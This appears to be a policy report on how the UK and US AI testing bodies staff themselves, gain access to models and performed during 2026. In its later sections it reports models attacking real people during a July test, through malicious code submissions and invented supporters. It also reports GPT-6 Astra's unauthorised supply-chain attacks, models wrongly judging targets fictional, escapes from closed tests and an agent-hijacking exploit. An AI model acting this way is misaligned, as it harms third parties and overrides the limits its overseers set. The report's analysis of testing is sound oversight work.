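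Departures in the two countries differed mainly in how much warning people had and where they went. Britain's departing leaders mostly stayed in or near government, and their successors already knew the institute. In Washington, Burns had no time to pass anything on. A team can survive frequent changes of leadership if people have time to hand over their work, which is another reason to plan departures.

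### Why people come anyway

Despite the pay, UK AISI has recruited people from leading developers. AISI says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Davies joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

Specialists take these jobs partly because they believe the work matters. The institute also advertises early access to several developers' unreleased models, plenty of computing power and freedom from commercial pressure. Few other jobs let people compare rival companies' best models before release. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, mostly sees OpenAI's models.

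But a sense of mission may not be enough to build a much larger team. The people most willing to give up company pay have probably joined already or will be among the first to apply. IFP's full version of CAISI would need about 150 more people than the centre seems to have now, and the last of them would be much harder to persuade than the first.

Many recruits don't plan to stay permanently. Some of the British staff told the New York Times that they were doing a "tour of duty", a limited period in government before returning to industry or academia. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the same phrase in July when he told Congress how he wanted CAISI to recruit.

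Tours of duty help in this field because knowledge goes out of date quickly. The New York Times notes that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained and built. Someone who has recently worked at a developer will know a good deal about this. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from passing on trade secrets, but not from using general experience, such as knowing which tools help a model most or when a low score looks wrong. After two or three years in government, much of this knowledge will be old, and a new arrival can bring more recent experience.

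People on two-year tours leave just as they become most useful. An engineer who spends three months learning the job has time to build about four ranges like Zero Energy, at five months each, and then takes that experience elsewhere. Good records help, but they rarely cover why the builders rejected a simpler design or which odd results turned out to be bugs.

### Testing a former or future employer

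Tours of duty also create conflicts of interest at both ends. A recruit may arrive with shares in a former employer or friends there, and selling the shares removes only the financial conflict. A tester who hopes to join a developer afterwards may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about it, or may be keener to find flaws, since finding a serious one is a good way to impress the company's security team. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the hope of a job had affected a tester's judgement in either direction.

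American law already covers the clearest cases. Federal employees may not work on matters that affect a company if they are negotiating a job with it or, with some exceptions, if they own its shares. But such a rule can leave a small team short of specialists. If CAISI had three hacking specialists and one had to stay away from OpenAI's models, only two could work on each new OpenAI release.

Governments could also require a waiting period before a tester joins a developer. A long wait would protect the tests better but put off recruits, because the chance to return to a well-paid job makes a period in government affordable. Six months might be a reasonable compromise, particularly if the government paid the tester's salary in the meantime. A second tester could also check important findings, which would catch some bias without delaying anyone's move to a developer.

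Governments could avoid many of these problems by refusing to hire people from the developers, but this would exclude most of those who have worked on frontier models. The resulting team would be more independent but would understand less of what it was assessing. Burns's removal was a step towards such a policy, because officials objected to his past employment even though he had given up his equity.

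The best arrangement is probably a permanent staff who maintain the tests and train newcomers, joined by specialists from industry for three or four years at a time. Britain comes closer to this than the United States. The leaders of its assessment work include both career officials and people from AI companies, but without turnover figures, outsiders can't tell whether the engineers who build the tests are a similar mix.

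## What do developers let governments test, and can they refuse?

Even a well-staffed team can only assess the models it can access. A developer can refuse to give the British government access to an unreleased closed model, and on paper it can refuse the American government too. In the European Union, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026, though that power probably doesn't cover every important model. British testers lost access to several important models during 2026, and the US government caused more of those losses than any developer did.

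### What each kind of access reveals

Access can range from an ordinary customer's account to a full copy of the model with records of how the developer built it. The table starts with the least revealing kind.

| Kind of access | What it lets testers learn | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What any customer can do with the model | Yes | Yes |
| Early version | What is coming, while there is time to prepare | Usually | Yes, from five developers |
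| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Yes | Frequently |
| Reasoning records | Whether the model cheated or noticed it was being tested | Incomplete for some models | Not disclosed |
| Parameters | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after retraining | Open-weight models; no closed ones publicly known | Open-weight models; no closed ones publicly known |
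| Training information | Why the model improved, and what might come next | No | Not disclosed |

Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and CAISI says developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers also need the ordinary version to measure how well its safeguards work.

An early version gives officials time, but it may be weaker than the one customers get. UK AISI saw Mythos Preview complete Cooling Tower only when it tested a second version. If a developer keeps improving a model after supplying an early version, officials' results can be out of date by launch.

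Without the parameters, testers generally have to run a closed model on the developer's machines. They can't retrain it to see how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards, and they have to trust that it is the same model the company will sell. The developer may also be able to see the test questions. But developers have a good reason not to share the parameters, because a foreign intelligence service could steal any extra copy. Software that lets outsiders study a model without holding a copy might help. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on such tools.

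Knowing how a model was trained matters most for predicting the next jump. If a model's hacking score doubled because the developer had trained it on thousands of similar exercises, the gain might not extend to other fields, whereas a new training method might soon improve several other abilities too. UK AISI's researchers would have to guess the cause, because developers don't tell them how leading models are trained.

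### The voluntary agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers to five. Meta was not one of the five.

The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. But they did not provide for any public account of the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is hard to interpret because it seems to include tests of models already on sale. CAISI doesn't say how many of the evaluations took place before release or how long the testers had.

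The newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies can take part. This matters most for weapons, because the quality of a test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device depends on how much the testers know about such devices, and they can't enter secret information into a company's website.

Britain relies on memoranda of understanding with developers, which record what each side intends to do but are not legally binding. Developers benefit from cooperating. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, UK AISI has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release, and a company would usually prefer that a government tester find these before a criminal does. Cooperation may also make a compulsory scheme look less necessary.

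In a parliamentary exchange in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether these voluntary commitments were enough. The minister replied that existing regulations cover AI at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots. Neither would give UK AISI access to a model before its release.

### How British testers lost access

The first interruption came from an American export control. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it cut off every customer.

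Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day. The directive's wording had covered British government testers, although it had not singled them out.

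Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. *The Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations had received it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. However, Google has said it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March 2025.

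Anthropic gave no public reason. UK AISI wrote in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that the company had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. If so, Anthropic was not singling out the institute. British testers also couldn't buy an account, because only approved partners could use the model.

The third interruption affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked them to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models the companies had launched two days earlier. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

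That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the beginning of September. One explanation is that American agencies had always expected to test models first, and had finished with Astra in time for the British to test it too. A rule about who tests first is less serious than a ban, but it can still leave the second tester no time before a launch.

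Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was nevertheless "very confident" of being able to test the latest generation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

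Open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to catch up at hacking, and seventeen days is between a twelfth and a seventh of that time. It is also much longer than the four days the institute later needed to run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. In the meantime, testers could presumably have used the September models as ordinary customers, but with the safeguards on.

These losses were related to what the models could do. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were restricted because they were unusually good at hacking, which is also why the institute would have wanted to test them. GPT-6 Astra is an important exception to this pattern. Still, a count of all the models the institute has tested would make its access to the most alarming ones look more reliable than it is.

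### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, June 2026) created a second American route to early access, run mainly by the security agencies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Officials set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only consults on the process's design, although CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISI plays a part in the finished framework.

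The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. They might include power companies or banks that need time to fix their systems before the public gets the model.

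The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. They are also a maximum, so a developer that offered only two days would be within the terms of the order. Offering none would not break any rule in it either. Section 3 also says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

British testers have no stated place in this sequence. If Washington treated UK AISI as one of the trusted partners, the institute could receive a model 30 days after the Americans did. If its assessment then took 30 days, as in the earlier example, British officials would get the results 60 days after the American government first saw the model. The White House's request in September looks like an informal version of this arrangement.

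The threshold also depends only on hacking ability. A model that suddenly became much better at designing pathogens or conducting AI research would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking. CAISI could still test it under its own broader agreements, but the agencies running the new process would have no reason under the order to ask for it.

A developer also has to volunteer its model before anyone can assess it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short.

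Outsiders can't tell how well officials have dealt with these problems. The administration finished the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers. That would leave out Chinese open-weight models.

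Semafor's columnist Reed defends some of the secrecy, arguing that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to hide the tests, but it doesn't explain why developers and the public can't know which kinds of model officials will review or how long a review may last. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that export rules for encryption and computer chips have long combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess them.

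### Can an American developer really refuse?

The order is voluntary, but the government has other ways to pressure companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick's export directive took Anthropic's newest models off the market. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. De Mooy describes a system that relied on pressure, in which developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

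TechTarget doubts that access will be voluntary in practice for companies that have federal contracts or hope to win them. Such a company could legally decline to submit a model, then lose a contract for some other stated reason.

The American government has shown that it can stop a company from distributing a model, a stronger power than most regulators have, but it has no general legal power to make the company give the model to CAISI for testing. It could threaten to block distribution unless the company allowed testing. That might work on a company about to launch a product, but it would be a slow and contentious way to get the routine access that testers need every few weeks.

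It could also make companies less open. CNA reports that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. According to Politico, Cairncross's office also asked developers to hold models back from Britain. A company that shows CAISI a worrying result may therefore be showing it to an official who can interfere with the model's launch. Some advocates hope the closer link will bring the centre more prominence and money, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación.

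### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions. It can also evaluate the model if that information is not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a serious risk from one of the most capable models. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

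The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has comparable powers.

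These powers are better suited to an investigation than to a quick first assessment. The Commission has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and would often ask for documents first. A developer could dispute each step. Open-weight models catch up with leading models within months, so if a dispute delayed the evaluation for months, the result would be useful mainly as evidence for a fine.

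The AI Act may also not cover the model that worries officials most. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* questions whether the Act applies to a model that its developer blocks in Europe, even if someone elsewhere uses it to hack European systems. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could probably stay outside the Commission's jurisdiction by not selling its most dangerous model in Europe, which is roughly what the American restrictions required anyway.

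In the best-documented European case so far, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, but the export directive blocked it days later. By the time ENISA started testing, Mythos 5.1 was already out, and Bloomberg reported that the agency did not have it.

This is weak evidence against compulsion, because most of the talks took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began. But it does show the limits of any power that applies only in Europe. If American law forbids a company to share a model with foreigners and European law requires it to, the company will probably obey American law, because the American government can imprison its executives.

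### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. If the model greatly sped up AI research, the next advance could be under way inside the company before any government tester had seen the model.

Internal models can also do damage outside the company. TNW describes an Anthropic review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. A government that waits for the launch would depend on the company choosing to disclose such behaviour. Congressman Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits over the past year.

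The existing arrangements only partly deal with this. CAISI has evaluated models that remained unreleased, so its agreements can cover them. Under Trump's order, a developer can approach the government while a model is still under development. But the 30 days are tied to a planned release to partners, and a model the company intends to keep for itself has no release date. In Europe the exemption for research and testing may apply. Britain plans to make organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, but these reports would help officials only after something had gone wrong.

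A developer's delay in disclosing a model could be much longer than any delay that testers cause. The earlier example of a 30-day assessment allowed four days for the team to learn that the model existed. If the developer instead used the model for 90 days before telling anyone, the total would rise to 116 days, and doubling the staff would still save only six days.

Developers could reasonably object that internal models change constantly and that nobody could test every version. A workable agreement might require notice only when a model does far better than its predecessor on an agreed set of tests, or before it gets broad access to the company's systems. Officials would then at least know when they had something to ask about. But the company would run the tests that trigger the notice, so government testers would need to check its results occasionally.

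### Models that anyone can download

A government can get complete access to an open-weight model without asking, but no earlier than anyone else. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and it later evaluated GLM-5.2. With an open model's parameters on their own machines, testers can read everything the model writes, retrain it, remove its safeguards and repeat a test as often as they like. The White House can't suspend this access. Testers still don't learn how the developer trained the model unless the developer publishes that too.

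Once a model is released, governments can only use tests to tell defenders what threats it poses. Some developers offer a model online for a short period before publishing its parameters, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. But Moonshot AI did so for commercial reasons, and the next developer may publish the parameters on the first day.

The best warning about an open-weight model usually comes from the closed models that precede it. So when Britain can't test a leading American model, it loses knowledge of that model and some of its warning about the Chinese models that will follow, which no agreement with Washington can restrict.

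### Free credits

Developers can also make testers dependent on them by giving them free use of models. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive up to £200 million in model credits, which pay for use of a company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab free use of theirs. The £200 million is about three times UK AISI's annual budget, and more than the £165 million for biosecurity in the October Budget.

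The credits' headline value probably overstates what the companies are giving up, because developers set the prices of their own models and spend less than that to run them. The lab also can't use the credits to pay a biologist or buy laboratory equipment. Still, serious research with frontier models is expensive, and the credits should allow experiments that the lab could not otherwise afford.

Researchers may build their work around one or two companies' models and then hesitate to publish something that might annoy the donors. The company would not need to threaten anyone, because a manager planning next year's experiments would know who had donated the computing. The risk is smaller for a laboratory that uses models as research tools than for a team that judges whether they are safe, but a biosecurity laboratory may well have to do both.

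The government could limit this dependence without turning down the money. Developers could commit the credits several years in advance, so that they couldn't withdraw them after an unwelcome finding. The government could publish the terms and keep some of its own money for tests of the donors' models. £5 million a year would pay for nearly 30 thorough sets of hacking tests at the $240,000 per set estimated earlier.

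### Does trust get testers further than compulsion?

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that a company will show a trusted partner more than it would show a regulator. Narayan made a version of this case in an answer to Parliament in March 2026, saying that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company forced to cooperate may supply exactly what the law lists and have its lawyers check every answer, while one that expects help in return may offer an early version of its model, switch off the filters and lend the testers an engineer.

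UK AISI has no legal powers, yet it has tested unreleased models from several developers with their safeguards removed. It has found weaknesses that the developers could then fix, which gives them a reason to keep submitting models. By contrast, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for months to get access to an older model.

The comparison isn't fair, though, because UK AISI had years to build its reputation before the Commission could enforce anything, and it has more specialists than most of its foreign counterparts. Developers might share just as much with UK AISI if the law required them to. Bank supervisors have extensive legal powers and also talk to staff at large banks almost every day. A bank may even be more candid because it knows the supervisor could get the information anyway.

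Good relations with developers also do little to protect the institute's access when a third party intervenes. The institute was apparently still on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, when the White House asked both companies to hold models back. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told TNW that any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". He expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset. The institute regained access in October, which counts against the strongest form of that prediction, but much could change in two years, and one more reversal would be enough to leave British officials without an assessment when they need one.

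Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a different conclusion from the Mythos 5.1 case. He wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could stop a developer that preferred not to cooperate from selling an untested model in Britain. But it would have done little in June, when Anthropic was forbidden to give foreigners access, and it might persuade some developers to launch in Britain last.

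Voluntary access has probably been deeper than anything a regulator could have obtained in the same period, but also easier to lose. A modest law could partly make up for that by requiring developers to tell the government when they have a much more capable model, including one they use only internally, and to provide a minimum period of access before selling it. Developers and testers could still agree on deeper access, such as to reasoning records or training information, as they do now.

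Britain more urgently needs an agreement with the United States. The two governments could fix how many days British testers wait for a model that American agencies are reviewing, or let both teams test it at the same time, as they did in late 2024. If the American agencies finished early, the British could start early. Even a promise of access after ten days would help Britain plan an assessment more than unlimited access that an official in Washington could suspend without notice.

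## How did the teams perform when capabilities jumped in 2026?

British testers had access when the year's first jump in hacking ability came in April 2026, and they published results within a week. Most of their later findings were also prompt and useful, although one of their tests went badly wrong in July. The American centre is much harder to judge. It kept testing models but had stopped publishing by November, and other officials made the year's biggest decisions about those models, apparently without relying much on its work.

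### Mythos Preview in April and May

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it from the public, fearing that people could use it to find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair important software first, as part of an initiative worth more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The New York Times reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

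UK AISI published its results on 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). UK AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A month later the institute published results for a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, the range for attacks on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

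| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April, exact day not public | UK AISI receives Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model |
| 13 April | UK AISI publishes its first results |
| Days after the announcement | The White House sets up a task force, and American financial regulators call in bank chiefs |
| Weeks after the announcement | CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, still has no access |
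| 13 May | UK AISI publishes results for the newer version |

The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small sets of results, two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

UK AISI published the first report six days after the announcement, but it may have had longer to test the model, since Anthropic could have supplied it before the announcement. The institute has not said when its testing began. TNW reports that Anthropic gave it the model in April. If so, the institute had the model for at most 12 days before publishing.

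Either is possible. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security, or about 4.7 million tokens an hour. At that speed, an attempt at The Last Ones using the full allowance of 100 million tokens would take about 21 hours. Ten attempts run in parallel would finish within a day, leaving several days to read the transcripts and write the report. But Mythos Preview may have run at a very different speed, and TNW may have meant only that the model came out in April. The public therefore waited six days for an independent assessment, but that wait doesn't establish how much time the institute needs to make one.

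UK AISI's assessment was useful partly because the institute had no model to sell, while Anthropic's warning was also good publicity. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests without causing a catastrophe. UK AISI's results supported the claim of a real advance, but the institute said it could not tell whether well-defended networks were at risk.

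### An uneven start in Washington

The American government seemed less ready, even though the model was American. According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve spoke to the heads of banks at an impromptu meeting. CISA, which is responsible for defending power companies, hospitals and other essential services, still couldn't use Mythos Preview weeks later.

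IFP was campaigning for a larger CAISI, so it had a reason to stress how unprepared the government was. But its point about CISA is specific and worrying. For several weeks, a British research institute knew more about the model from direct testing than CISA, which had to protect American infrastructure from it.

CAISI's role is unclear. Its agreement with Anthropic covered major new models, so it may well have tested Mythos Preview, but it doesn't seem to have published an assessment. It also changed directors that month. The episode shows that a standing team is not enough, since the United States had one and the agency that most needed to understand the model still had to wait. A government also needs to decide in advance who gets a model and who gets the test results.

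### The July test that reached real people

In late July UK AISI ran an exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers switched off the developers' hacking filters and gave the models open internet access so they could download tools. Both choices were common in the field.

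In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. The project's maintainer refused. The institute investigated and found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that several attempts had failed only because a person was alert.

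Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. Those nine are 21 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of the 44 runs with other models. These rates are a poor estimate of how often the behaviour would happen elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One model left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later ones found and used the accounts it had set up.

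The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. They responded quickly, stopping every run and isolating the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the alert came from general security monitoring.

UK AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The institute exists to help governments avoid this same mistake of relying on precautions designed for earlier models. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear unsolvable unless the model went beyond what the testers had intended, but the institute saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

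The institute said it would restrict internet access, monitor runs in real time and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also planned an independent review by METR, the research non-profit. By November it had made at least the first of these changes, running the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The builders of that range still missed the router mistake, so the checks on test design probably need more work than the network controls.

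### Turning the accident into a test

UK AISI next tested whether other models would behave the same way, this time in a simulation with no access to real systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in early September, again with the hacking filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else.

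The first two percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those are the real numbers and the runs were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were part of the exercise, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, frequently asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company can supervise an AI agent more easily when the agent asks first, but only if a person answers the request.

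The main weakness of the test is that a model may notice it is in a simulation and behave differently. An attack on people the model believes to be fictional is arguably weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. To investigate this after the July incident, UK AISI's own researchers recreated the original test in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

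Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take such behaviour seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that too readily decides its victims are imaginary could make that mistake outside a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did in July.

An independent test was especially useful here because OpenAI's own figures were more encouraging. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discusses OpenAI tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol followed harmful instructions from other AI agents 52 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra was the worse of the two. The results may both be correct, since they measure different behaviour. The post attributes the difference to OpenAI training away particular faults without removing their cause, which is plausible, but two sets of tests can't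 establish it. The results do show that officials who relied only on the developer's tests could have thought the problem was shrinking.

The September work also suggests how quickly a permanent team can respond to a new kind of danger. UK AISI said information from earlier incidents had helped it design the evaluation. If it began after 28 July, it had a working test within about five weeks, compared with five months for Zero Energy. But a test built from an old incident checks for a failure that has already happened, and the institute called finding new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

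### From test to publication

The institute's later findings took longer to appear than its first report on Mythos Preview.

| Model | When the count starts | Public findings | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Announcement, 7 April | 13 April | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (with CAISI) | Release, 16 July | 23 July | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised attacks | Release, early September | 28 September | About 25 |
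| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | First day of testing, 10 November | 1 December | 21 |

The starting points differ, so the table can't show that the institute became slower. But running a test can be a small part of the total time. UK AISI finished running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, then took 18 more to publish. Some of those 18 days must have gone to checking the results and preparing advice for the public.

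Officials may have known much sooner. The New York Times reports that the institute shares a lot of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. At least part of the September finding also seems to have been public before the full report, because the LessWrong post quotes an earlier description. The date of the first private briefing matters more to a minister than the date of publication, but the government hasn't published the dates of its briefings.

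### What developers did with the findings

Assessments most clearly affected developers' safeguards. The institute's red team, which looks for ways around a model's protections, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times. The team gives its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found.

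Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had already received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. Their findings led the company to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

CAISI did similar work in July 2025, when it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI's testers thought at first that nobody could exploit the flaws. They then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the collaboration led to real improvements in security. OpenAI chose which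 examples to publish, but it had little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product.

All these changes affected how developers released models, not whether they released them. GPT-6 Astra still came out in early September after UK AISI had tested it. OpenAI may have thought its ordinary filters were enough, because it had designed them to block the kind of attack the institute had seen. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release in 2026 because of a finding by either team.

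### A route to the people who need warning

The institute can also pass its findings to the NCSC, Britain's cyber-defence agency. The two had already written a joint article on how defenders should prepare for the newest models when UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview. The institute then consulted the NCSC on its harder ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This may help explain why the NCSC had its advice on Zero Energy ready the same day as the results.

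That is probably the institute's most important practical advantage over CAISI. A hospital manager has little use for the average number of steps a model completed on a range, but can act when a familiar agency recommends taking an old server offline. The NCSC can also give such advice without waiting for a new law.

Advice alone may not achieve much, however. Engadget reported in December that some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state benefits, had been down for days because of an AI-powered hack. The attack shows that parts of the British government were still vulnerable eight months after the first report on Mythos Preview. It doesn't show that the warnings failed, because nobody knows how many other attacks they prevented.

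### Who decided the American restrictions

In June the American government faced a major decision that its testing centre, CAISI, could inform. The commerce secretary's export order of 12 June took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and the government lifted it 18 days later. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested the model only days before the order. Chris Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

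According to Transformer, CAISI's tests seem to have made little difference. Transformer describes the order as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

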